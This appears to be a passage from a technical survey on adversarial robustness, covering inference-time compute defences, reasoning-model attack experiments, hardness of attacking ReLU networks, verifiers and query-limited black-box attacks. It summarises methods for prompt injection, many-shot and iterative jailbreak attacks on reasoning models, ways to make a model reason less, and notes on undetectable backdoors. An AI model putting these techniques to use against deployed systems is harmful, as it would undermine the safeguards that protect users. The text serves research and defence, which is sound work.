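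An active defence succeeds here. During training, the defender stores some states and publishes a model that uses them to answer natural inputs, but the defender does not need this model to answer the attacker. When an input at level $\ell$ arrives, the defender continues the computation from the state it contains for $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps, or 1,000 steps at level 1,000,000. An attacker with a budget comparable to the training budget $S$ cannot reach a level much higher than $S$, so about $\sqrt{S}$ steps are always enough. This also rules out a transferable attack, because the procedure is itself a small defender that no attacker of size $O(S)$ can fool.

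The theorem limits the published model's computation per input to well below $\sqrt{S}$. Without this limit, the defender could publish the procedure that continues the computation, and the active defence would have no advantage. The comparison is therefore between a model that uses little computation per input and a defender who uses more.

A second task avoids this restriction by making examples the scarce resource. A valid answer must prove knowledge of a certain number of distinct signatures, which a party can get only from examples. An active defence trained on $K$ examples withstands attackers who see at most $K/4$ examples, and it draws $4\sqrt{K}$ fresh ones after the input arrives (400 for $K = 10{,}000$). Every published model of polynomial size trained on $K$ examples fails on this task, even if it uses its full size on each input, because it cannot collect more signatures later.

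Active defences have no comparable advantage in classification, because the defender could include the later computation in its flagging rule and flag every input on which the result differs from the published model's label. It is still unknown whether every generative task has an attack or a defence once the advantage is quadratic, and whether some classification task has neither when the advantage is smaller.

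The assumptions behind these results differ considerably:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Every learnable classification task has an attack or a defence | Nothing unproved |
| A task with a transferable attack, 2024 version | Fully homomorphic encryption |
| A task with a transferable attack, later version | Public-key encryption |
| An active defence that uses extra running time | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, a computation that parallel processors cannot shorten much, and short proofs that a party can update after each step |
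| An active defence that uses extra examples | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, signatures, and short proofs that someone knows a secret without revealing it |

Gluch and colleagues did not try to minimise the assumptions in the last two rows. They also assume that the work needed for each step on encrypted data does not grow with the length of the whole computation. Known schemes achieve this only if it is safe to encrypt a key under itself.

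### Experiments with longer reasoning

Reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, also compute after they see the input. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects these models from attacks. The researchers used OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini and did not train either against the attacks. They varied the reasoning effort and the attacker's resources separately and measured how often the attack succeeded.

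In the arithmetic tests, the attacker controlled part of the prompt, which the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct result plus 1, or the correct result times 7. Testing each goal on three types of problem gave nine combinations. One attack filled the prompt with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a language model wrote up to 25 attempts and could learn from earlier failures. A third optimised the numerical representation of the prompt directly.

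In other tests, the model had to read a web page containing malicious instructions, was asked for harmful information or was shown misleading images. Some of the images were adversarial examples that other researchers had optimised against Google's Bard. The attacker never optimised an image against o1 itself, so the image test was weaker than the gradient attacks on image classifiers.

In many of these settings, the attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning did not reduce the success rate for requests for harmful information, because the attacker often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Human raters often disagreed about these cases. In some other settings, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.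 Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that makes the model reason less, and suggested that attackers might divert its reasoning into unproductive work.

The paper lists four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must separate instructions from data, rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. The experiments test only the last requirement, and longer reasoning helped the model apply the rules to such cases.

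### Later tests

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in smaller open-source models, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning. But when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. For example, if each step has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing something it should not, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent over 10 steps and about 63 percent over 1,000 steps.

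The benefit of extra computation also depends on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the benefit is larger when the components of the attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain this. It recommends first training or briefly fine-tuning the model on attacked data, so that the same amount of reasoning gives more protection.

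The evidence on image classifiers is less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that do extra processing on each image when it arrives. None was more robust than a fixed model against attacks designed for that specific defence, and all of them needed more computation to classify an image.

### How much the theorem explains

Gluch and colleagues describe their theorem as formal evidence that computation at inference can improve robustness. The theorem proves that this is possible, but it explains little about why reasoning models improved in the experiments.

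In the theorem's running-time task, the active defence ignores the trained model and continues the calculation contained in the input. A reasoning model, however, uses what it learned in training, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests that its gains depend heavily on that training. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse its trained model.

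The tasks in the experiments also do not match the theorem well. The theorem requires a task with many valid answers, but some of the clearest experimental gains came from arithmetic, where only one answer is right. Longer reasoning helped least with requests for harmful information, which allow many acceptable responses. These results do not contradict the theorem, because it covers only one artificial task. For tasks with one right answer, the argument against a separation concerns detecting attacks, so longer reasoning may still help a model answer correctly.

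In the theorem, the attacker also sends its inputs once, before the extra computation begins, and never observes that computation. The theorem therefore does not cover the reversal that Wu and colleagues found, or attackers who revise their prompts after each failure.

Finally, the theorem covers every attacker below a stated size, but the experiments tested only particular attacks. Reasoning effort would act as a security parameter only if each increase added much more computation to the best possible attack than to the defence, and none of these experiments measured the best possible attack.

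## NP-hardness of attacking ReLU networks

Finding adversarial examples for ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm that always succeeded would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. For a small image classifier, a solver can compute the best possible attack by finding the nearest input with a different label and proving that no nearer one exists, but the search can take extremely long. Nobody knows how to compute the best possible attack on a reasoning model. The hardness result doesn't require signatures or other additions to the input. However, it concerns only the worst case, and attackers routinely find adversarial examples for trained networks.

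The theorems concern ReLU networks, which compute their outputs using only additions, multiplications by constants and the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$$

Without the ReLUs, the network would be a linear function, and an attacker could find adversarial examples by linear programming, which takes polynomial time. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes this point for verification in general. With ReLUs, the attacker has to work out which ones pass on their input and which output zero. Each pattern gives a different linear program, and 1,000 ReLUs have up to $2^{1000}$ patterns.

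### Turning a formula into a network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The problem is to decide whether some input meets given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an attack exists is the special case where the conditions describe a small region around one image and a wrong label. Special cases can be easier than the general problem, so a separate proof was needed. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that this case is also NP-complete, assuming that inputs have a fixed precision, as image files do.

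The proof shows that a network can evaluate any 3SAT formula. Such a formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause requires at least one of three variables or negated variables to be true. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. Here is a small example, in which $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not":

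$$(a \lor b \lor c)\ \land\ (\lnot a \lor b \lor c)\ \land\ (a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c)$$

Marro and Lombardi build logic gates out of ReLUs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a more compact network that is easier to follow:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 stand for true and values below 0.5 for false.
2. For each input $z$, the network computes how true it is, $2z - 1$, and how false it is, $1 - 2z$. It limits both values to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs each. An input of 0.9 is 0.8 true and 0 false.
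3. For each clause, the network adds the three matching values and limits the sum to the same range.
4. The output is the sum over all clauses.

To make this a classifier, let the label be "yes" if the output exceeds 2.5 and "no" otherwise. The natural input sets every variable to 0.5, and the attacker may change each variable by up to 0.5, so it can give each one any value from 0 to 1.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output | Label |
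|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| (0.4, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The last row is an adversarial example and also a solution of the formula. Intermediate values such as those in the third row cannot help the attacker. If a clause is false after rounding every input to 0 or 1, all three of its values were already zero before rounding. The output therefore never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, so an output above 2.5 means that this assignment satisfies all three clauses.

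The same construction turns a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses into a network with 3,601 ReLUs. An attack algorithm that succeeded whenever an adversarial example exists would decide whether the formula has a solution. The opposite problem, proving that a network has no adversarial example near an input, is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

### Simpler networks and approximate answers

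Later results show that the hardness does not depend on large or deep networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves hardness even for networks with a single input and a single output, which is possible because one number can hold many bits in its digits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks that run repeatedly and are only four ReLUs wide, and extends the result to smooth activation functions at a width of six.

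*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying robustness is coNP-complete under several definitions, including one that limits how fast the output may change with the input.

Even an approximate answer can be infeasible for a defender to compute, such as a safe radius that is at least half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true distance for networks with $n$ neurons. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9.

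### Choosing robust parameters

Solving an NP problem means deciding whether something exists, such as an adversarial example. Solving a problem in $\Sigma_2^P$, the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, means deciding whether something exists that works against every response. An example is deciding whether the first player in a game has a move to which the second player has no winning reply. Most complexity theorists believe that some $\Sigma_2^P$ problems would remain infeasible even for a computer that could solve every NP problem in a single step.

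Robust training has this form, because the defender looks for parameters that give every nearby input the same label. Marro and Lombardi prove in their second theorem that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete even for a single input.

The formula above can illustrate the proof. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are now parameters that the defender sets during training, and only $a$ is an input. If the defender makes $b$ true and $c$ false, the attacker can satisfy the formula with any value of $a$. If the defender makes both false, the first clause requires $a$ to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no adversarial example exists. Two parameters have only four possible settings, but 100 parameters have $2^{100}$, and the defender has to solve an NP-hard attack problem to check each one.

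The theorem does not require the classifier to be accurate, so a defender who could choose any parameters could make the network robust by setting all weights to zero, which gives every input the same label. The problem is hard only because it restricts which parameters are allowed, and in the proof each parameter must be 0 or 1. The printed definition requires the network to be robust *if* its parameters are allowed, so any forbidden setting would satisfy it. The proof correctly requires both that the parameters be allowed and that the network be robust.

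Wurm shows that when a network's parameters are real-valued unknowns, the problem's conditions become polynomial equations, because unknown weights multiply other unknowns, whereas fixed weights are constants. Deciding whether some combination of parameters and inputs produces a forbidden output is then as hard as solving systems of such equations over the real numbers, even for networks without ReLUs. Wurm places the problem of repairing a network's parameters at the second level of a separate complexity hierarchy for problems over the real numbers.

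Marro and Lombardi suggest that their theorem helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, such as defensive distillation, ensembles of weak defences and a number of detectors. They add that in other fields, problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy are much harder in practice than NP problems. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem cannot explain the attackers' success. It compares two problems that are both infeasible in the worst case, and the attackers succeeded because the networks they faced were much easier to attack than the worst case. A defender can also choose a type of network that is easy to make robust, whereas the theorem covers the worst possible choice.

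### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that does its work after the input arrives. It takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and attacks every input itself:

1. It looks for an input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ to which $f$ gives a different label from $x$.
2. If it finds one, it refuses to answer or passes $x$ to a slower and more reliable classifier, such as a person.
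3. Otherwise it returns $f(x)$.

If Counter-Attack uses an exact attack, which finds an input within $\varepsilon$ that has a different label whenever one exists, no attacker can change the answer to a different label by moving an input by at most $\varepsilon$. If $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and has a different label, then $x$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$, so a search from $x'$ will find $x$ or another input with a different label, and Counter-Attack will refuse to answer. This holds even against computationally unbounded attackers, so within this radius the defence does not depend on computational hardness.

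The guarantee also holds for other measures of distance, usually with a smaller radius. For example, if Counter-Attack uses Euclidean distance and a radius of 2.8 on images of 784 pixels, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel at once.

However, Counter-Attack refuses every natural input within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. Since the security game counts refusals on untouched inputs as errors, Counter-Attack's risk equals the original classifier's adversarial risk. If 60 percent of images have an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ or already get the wrong label, Counter-Attack fails on the same 60 percent even without an attack. It is useful when a refusal does less harm than a wrong answer.

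A heuristic attack, such as gradient search, is much faster but may miss adversarial examples. With such an attack, Counter-Attack refuses only inputs that are near the boundary, but it may answer on some that it should refuse. If it instead computes a lower bound on the distance to the boundary and answers only when the bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, it refuses every input near the boundary but may also refuse safe ones.

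Computational hardness matters only for attackers who can move the input further than $\varepsilon$. Such an attacker needs a mislabelled input surrounded by inputs with the same wrong label, because Counter-Attack rejects any other mislabelled input. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding one is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, while running the defence with an exact attack is only NP-hard, so the attacker's problem is harder. They also point out that no polynomial-time classifier can be this hard to attack, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the classifier on it.

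This advantage again exists only in the worst case. Suppose $f$ is linear, the input lies 3 units from the boundary and $\varepsilon$ is 2. If an attacker moves the input slightly more than 5 units straight across the boundary, it ends up more than 2 units past the boundary, so Counter-Attack returns the wrong label. The attacker can find the direction by computing a single gradient. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that Counter-Attack is probably easy to fool in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than $\varepsilon$.

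### Heuristic attacks compared with exact search

Marro and Lombardi tested how reliable heuristic attacks are by comparing them with exact search on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each dataset, they trained nine small networks (about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters) using three architectures and three training methods. For about 2,250 test images per dataset, they measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example, where distance means the largest change to any pixel value.

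The pool of heuristic attacks consisted of six published attacks and random noise. For each image, the researchers kept the closest adversarial example that any of these attacks found. They ran the pool once with slow settings and once with faster ones. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, which translates the network into an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables and gives it to a general-purpose solver. The table shows how much the attacks overestimated the exact distance on average.

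| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| All seven, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Best single attack, slow settings | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| One-step gradient attack | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

To cause a misclassification, random noise has to move an image about 5 times the minimum distance on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10. The gradient therefore contains most of the information an attacker needs, and combining several attacks provides nearly all the rest. The combined attacks overestimated the minimum distance by an average of 0.18 to 9.5 percent, depending on the network.

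These figures are direct evidence that the small networks have almost no robustness gap. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the attack overestimates every distance by 4 percent. It then misses only the images whose true distance lies between 0.048 and 0.05. If distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, these images would be 2 percent of the total, so the gap would be at most about 2 percentage points.

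Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made the heuristic attacks slightly less accurate. With the slow settings, the overestimate was larger for the adversarially trained version of all six architectures than for the ordinary version, and the largest increase was from 4.5 to 8.8 percent. Adversarial training may therefore create a small gap between robustness to bounded and unbounded attackers, though most of the robustness it adds would hold against both.

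The comparison leaves out the images for which the solver did not establish the exact distance. These were on average 11.95 percent of the images for MNIST and 16.30 percent for CIFAR-10, and 44 percent for one CIFAR-10 network. They were the hardest cases for exact search, so if this experiment contains a larger gap, it is most likely among them.

The results also don't show that Counter-Attack is secure when it uses heuristic attacks. Marro and Lombardi measured distances from ordinary test images, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which the heuristic search fails.

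Exact search took far more computation. The slow attacks and the solver together took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs, for roughly 40,000 combinations of image and network, or a little over one core-hour each. With the faster settings, the pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or 0.7 seconds per combination. A defender who wanted the full guarantee of Counter-Attack would have to run the exact search on every input, even for networks this small.

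### Why worst-case hardness gives no security

NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm can succeed on every network, unless P equals NP. But an attacker needs to succeed on only one trained network, which may be easier to attack than the networks constructed in the hardness proof. The signature constructions avoid this problem because their hardness holds on average over keys that the source draws at random.

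In a network built from a hard formula, an input that satisfies 1,199 of 1,200 clauses can still be far from any solution, so an attacker's steady progress may not lead to one. In a trained image classifier, by contrast, the small effects of many pixel changes add up.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random irregularities in the weights, like those in any real network, are not enough to make the hard networks easy to verify. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of a network that evaluates a 3SAT formula. The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. With 6,000 clauses, the network's highest output is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second.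 The noise shifts the output by at most about 54 on average, which is too little to make the two cases overlap.

An efficient verifier for all such noisy networks would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for NP problems, which most researchers consider impossible. But the argument still depends on choosing a hard original network, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

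A defender could try to exploit the theorem by building a hard formula into a classifier. This would add adversarial examples that are hard to find without removing the easy ones, and an attacker needs only one. The defense would also depend on the stronger assumption that NP is hard on average.

Wurm draws a similar distinction for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Deciding whether a network has a trigger that works on every input in a given set is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if the trigger's values come from a fixed list, but a detector can still succeed on many actual networks. By contrast, Goldwasser and colleagues have shown how to construct a network so that no efficient detector can find its backdoor, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

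### How far exact verifiers reach

Exact verifiers have improved considerably since Reluplex. In an annual competition, each tool receives a network and a property, such as robustness within a given radius, and must either prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, had 18 test cases with an average time limit of 20 minutes. For networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify small photographs, the average limit was 100 seconds.

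The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time on many cases. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify. The competition problem is also easier than the one Marro and Lombardi studied, because a tool only has to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, not find the exact distance to the nearest one.

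Several competitors first run a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if it fails. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth out of thirteen, runs a standard gradient attack and then computes bounds on the network's output. The best tools add a systematic search that splits the problem into smaller cases, which can take exponential time. The AI coding assistant Claude Code, which two researchers used over two months, wrote the second-place tool, vibecheck.

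An exact verifier stands in for an unbounded attacker, so researchers can measure a robustness gap well only in networks small enough to verify exactly. Marro and Lombardi found almost no gap in networks with at most 80,000 parameters. Exact search cannot yet show whether the same is true of the largest classifiers in use.

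## Attackers limited by the number of queries

Exact verifiers and gradient attacks both need the network's weights. If a company runs its classifier on its own servers, an attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The security game lets such a black-box attacker make any polynomial number of queries, but a real service may allow only a few hundred per customer per day.

A query limit restricts what the attacker can learn but not how much it can compute. For example, the classifier described earlier stores a random string of $n$ bits, and each query rules out only one string, however much the attacker computes. Theorems about query limits therefore need no cryptographic assumption and would hold even if P equalled NP.

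### A linear classifier

The answers of most classifiers reveal more than this. Suppose the label depends on whether the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, and the service reports the score. The shortest way to change the label is to move the input along $w$. An attacker who does not know $w$ can measure how fast the score changes in a direction $u$ by querying $x$ and a point slightly further along $u$. After measuring $q$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, its best estimate of $w$ is

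$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (w \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Each direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared length of $w$ in $d$ dimensions, so $g$ captures $q/d$ of it, as Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) show in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*. Moving along $g$ changes the score more slowly than moving along $w$, and the attacker has to move further by a factor of about

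$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|g\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{q}}$$

A 32 by 32 colour image has $d = 3{,}072$ values, so the factor is about 55 for one direction, 5.5 for 100 and 1.8 for 1,000. With 3,072 directions, the attacker knows $w$ exactly.

If $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction, no attacker can capture more than $q/d$ on average, even with unlimited computing power and the ability to choose each query after seeing the previous answers. This is because, whatever the attacker has measured, the rest of $w$ is still equally likely to point in any direction within the remaining dimensions.

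Suppose the shortest successful change has length 0.5 and the perturbation budget is 2. The attacker's change can then be up to 4 times as long as the shortest one, and finding such a change takes about 190 queries. A limit of 50 queries would usually stop the attacker, but a limit of 500 would not. A query limit gives much weaker protection than a cryptographic key, because the ratio between the two lengths can never exceed about $\sqrt{d}$ and shrinks steadily as the attacker makes more queries.

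Hiding the scores helps only a little. An attacker who sees only labels can first find a point on the decision boundary, and then each further query tells it whether the score rises or falls in one direction. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculate that $q$ such answers capture on average a fraction

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$$

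of the squared length. For large $q$, this is about 64 percent of what $q$ scores would capture. With 100 queries, the factor rises from 5.5 to 6.9, not counting the queries needed to find the boundary.

### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds for 99 percent of training sets. The attacker makes its queries first and then commits to a plan that specifies how to change every possible input. It succeeds if the plan causes at least half as many errors as the best possible plan with the same perturbation budget.

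This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or the random choices made in training. If it knew both, it could repeat the training and would need no queries. If the training dataset is public, only the random choices are unknown.

Their basic theorem follows from a counting argument. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, so it chooses among at most $2^q$ plans. Suppose each fixed plan works against at most a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training could produce. To succeed with probability 0.99, the attacker needs

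$$2^q\, p \ge 0.99, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge \log_2 \frac{0.99}{p}$$

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound guarantees 1,000 queries only if $p$ is below about $2^{-1000}$. It can also be far below the number of queries actually needed. For the classifier with the stored string, the bound is about $n$ queries, although finding the string takes about $2^n$.

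Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length $m$, one for each class, separated by a distance $z$ that is at least some constant. There are $2m$ training examples, and the attacker may move an input by $z/10$. The query complexity grows at least in proportion to $m$, because each answer depends only on nearby training examples and gives no information about distant parts of the boundary.

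However, this bound applies only to attackers who must cause nearly all possible errors, which is a stricter requirement than causing half of them. An attacker who wants to change one particular input only has to explore the area around it, and the number of queries this takes does not grow with $m$. The number of queries also depends on the classifier. If the defender separates the same two segments with a straight line, the attacker can locate the line with two binary searches, however many training examples there are.

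Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy. Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the natural risk and $\eta$ a lower bound on the adversarial risk, both for 99 percent of training sets. Suppose also that no point within the perturbation budget of a natural input is misclassified by more than a fraction $C\delta$ of the classifiers that training could produce. Then the query complexity is at least

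$$\log_2 \frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

For a natural risk of 1 percent, an adversarial risk of 90 percent and $C = 1$, the bound is only five queries. The condition on $C$ is also doubtful for image classifiers, because the same altered image often fools networks trained by different people. If one altered image fools 30 percent of the possible networks, $C$ is at least 30 and the bound drops to zero.

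The theorem is more useful when errors are extremely rare. Głuch and Urbanke consider a network that separates points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate is $10^{-20}$, or about $2^{-66}$, yet half of the points have an adversarial example within 0.18 of them. For such networks, the bound grows in proportion to the exponent, which is 66 here.

For an error rate of 1 percent, they prove a bound proportional to the dimension $d$, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. They conjecture that the real network's errors are at least as hard to locate. They also expect an attack with about $d^2$ queries to work, because the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described by about $d^2$ numbers.

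A defender can also add randomness to an existing classifier. Głuch and Urbanke describe a general method that at most doubles the natural risk and guarantees a query complexity proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the classes and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with classes 10 units apart, a bound of 100 queries requires a budget of about 0.0018, up to a constant factor. This is less than half the smallest change that an 8-bit file can record in a single colour value. They write that an efficient method with a query complexity exponential in $d$ would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness, but they do not have one.

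### Certifying and learning with queries

A customer checking the robustness of a hosted classifier, like an attacker, can make only a limited number of queries. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies how many label queries such a check takes. Suppose the classifier divides a plane with a straight line, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to both coordinates. The inputs within distance 1 of a point then form a square. Any line that separates part of the square from its centre also separates at least one corner, so querying the centre and the four corners is enough to check robustness at that point.

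With ordinary Euclidean distance, the allowed inputs form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because a line could always cut off a thin sliver of the disc between the points that the customer has checked. A finite number is enough if the customer accepts either answer for inputs that are safe at radius 1 but not at radius 1.01. A polygon with 23 corners fits between the two circles, and the customer only needs to check its corners. But even this relaxed check is impossible for some simple classifiers, such as one that gives a different label to a single unknown point.

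A perfect attacker finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. Ashtiani and colleagues also prove that if a class of classifiers with VC dimension $V$ has a perfect attacker that makes only a constant number of queries per input, all within the allowed distance, then a learner can reach a robust error of $\epsilon$ with about $t \log^2 t$ examples, where $t = V/\epsilon^2$. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors even under attack, and that a learner can always reconstruct a suitable classifier in the class from a small part of the training data.

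They conclude that if robust learning requires much more data than this, adversarial examples must be hard to find. This is true only for perfect attackers. An attacker who misses a tenth of the adversarial examples, or who also queries distant inputs, could still need few queries and do great damage.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) gives the queries to the learner instead, which can ask for the true labels of points near its training examples. A prediction on an altered input is correct if it matches the true label of that altered input. The paper studies rules such as "the label is 1 if bits 2, 5 and 9 are all 1". Under the uniform distribution, the queries do not help much with these rules, because the total number of examples and queries needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip.

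With a more powerful query, the learner asks whether its classifier is correct everywhere within distance $\lambda$ of a training example, and receives a counterexample if it is not. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the attacker's budget, learning that works for every distribution is impossible. For example, suppose every training input is all zeros and the attacker can flip three bits. One rule requires the first three bits to be 1, and another requires the first four. Queries with $\lambda = 2$ cannot distinguish the rules, but the rules disagree on 1110 followed by zeros, which the attacker can reach.

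When $\lambda$ equals the budget, learning is possible. For rules on 100 bits, about 11,400 examples and 11,600 queries suffice for a robust error of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds general lower bounds on the expected number of such queries. In practice, the learner needs a strong attack algorithm to supply the counterexamples, so Gourdeau and colleagues regard these queries as a form of adversarial training.

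### Query counts for image classifiers

Ma and colleagues ran label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the average Euclidean length of the smallest successful change after a given number of queries. They count an attack as successful if this length is below about 12.3 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, equivalent to a typical change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value.

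The table compares Sign-OPT, a standard label-only attack, with the paper's own attack, Prior-OPT, which also uses five surrogates. A surrogate is a model that the attacker owns and whose gradients it can compute without querying the target.

| Target and attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, no surrogate | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101, five surrogates | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
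| Swin Transformer, no surrogate | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin Transformer, five surrogates | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT, no surrogate | 57.9 | 35.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| GC ViT, five surrogates | 33.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

With surrogates, the average change falls below the threshold within 2,000 queries for all three targets. Without them, this takes 2,000 to 10,000 queries, depending on the target.

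The linear case explains the results without surrogates fairly well. These images have 150,528 values, so the formula for label-only attacks predicts changes of about 15 times the minimum after 1,000 queries, 7 times after 5,000 and 5 times after 10,000. For ResNet-101, the measured changes are 23, 6 and 3 times the smallest average that any attack reached. The true minimum may be smaller, in which case the measured factors would be larger.

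Forcing a particular wrong label takes more queries than forcing any wrong label. On a vision transformer, HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, needed 5,000 queries to reach an average change of 9.0 when any wrong label counted as success, and 20,000 queries to reach 8.9 when the target label was fixed.

These figures do not apply to language models, because an attacker who rewords a request starts with good guesses about what might work.

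### Surrogate models

A surrogate is valuable because its gradient gives the attacker a promising direction to try before querying the target. Suppose this gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It then captures $0.3^2$, or 9 percent, of the squared length of the target's gradient. For a linear classifier, capturing the same share with random directions would take about 276 of them on average with 3,072 inputs, and about 13,500 with 150,528 inputs.

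The attacker can also combine both sources of information. If $D$ is the squared cosine similarity, Cheng and colleagues show that a surrogate and $q$ random directions together capture on average

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1 - D)$$

For $d = 3{,}072$ and $q = 100$, the surrogate above reduces the factor from 5.5 to 2.9 but requires one extra query. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) applies the same idea to attackers who can see scores, by choosing random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient. In the comparison *Back in Black* (2021), this attack succeeded more often and needed fewer queries than competing attacks on most networks.

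A surrogate may not help if its architecture is very different from the target's. When Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, the average change after 10,000 queries was 5.2, compared with 4.6 for Sign-OPT without a surrogate. Adding ConViT, which is more similar to the target, reduced the average change to 3.6.

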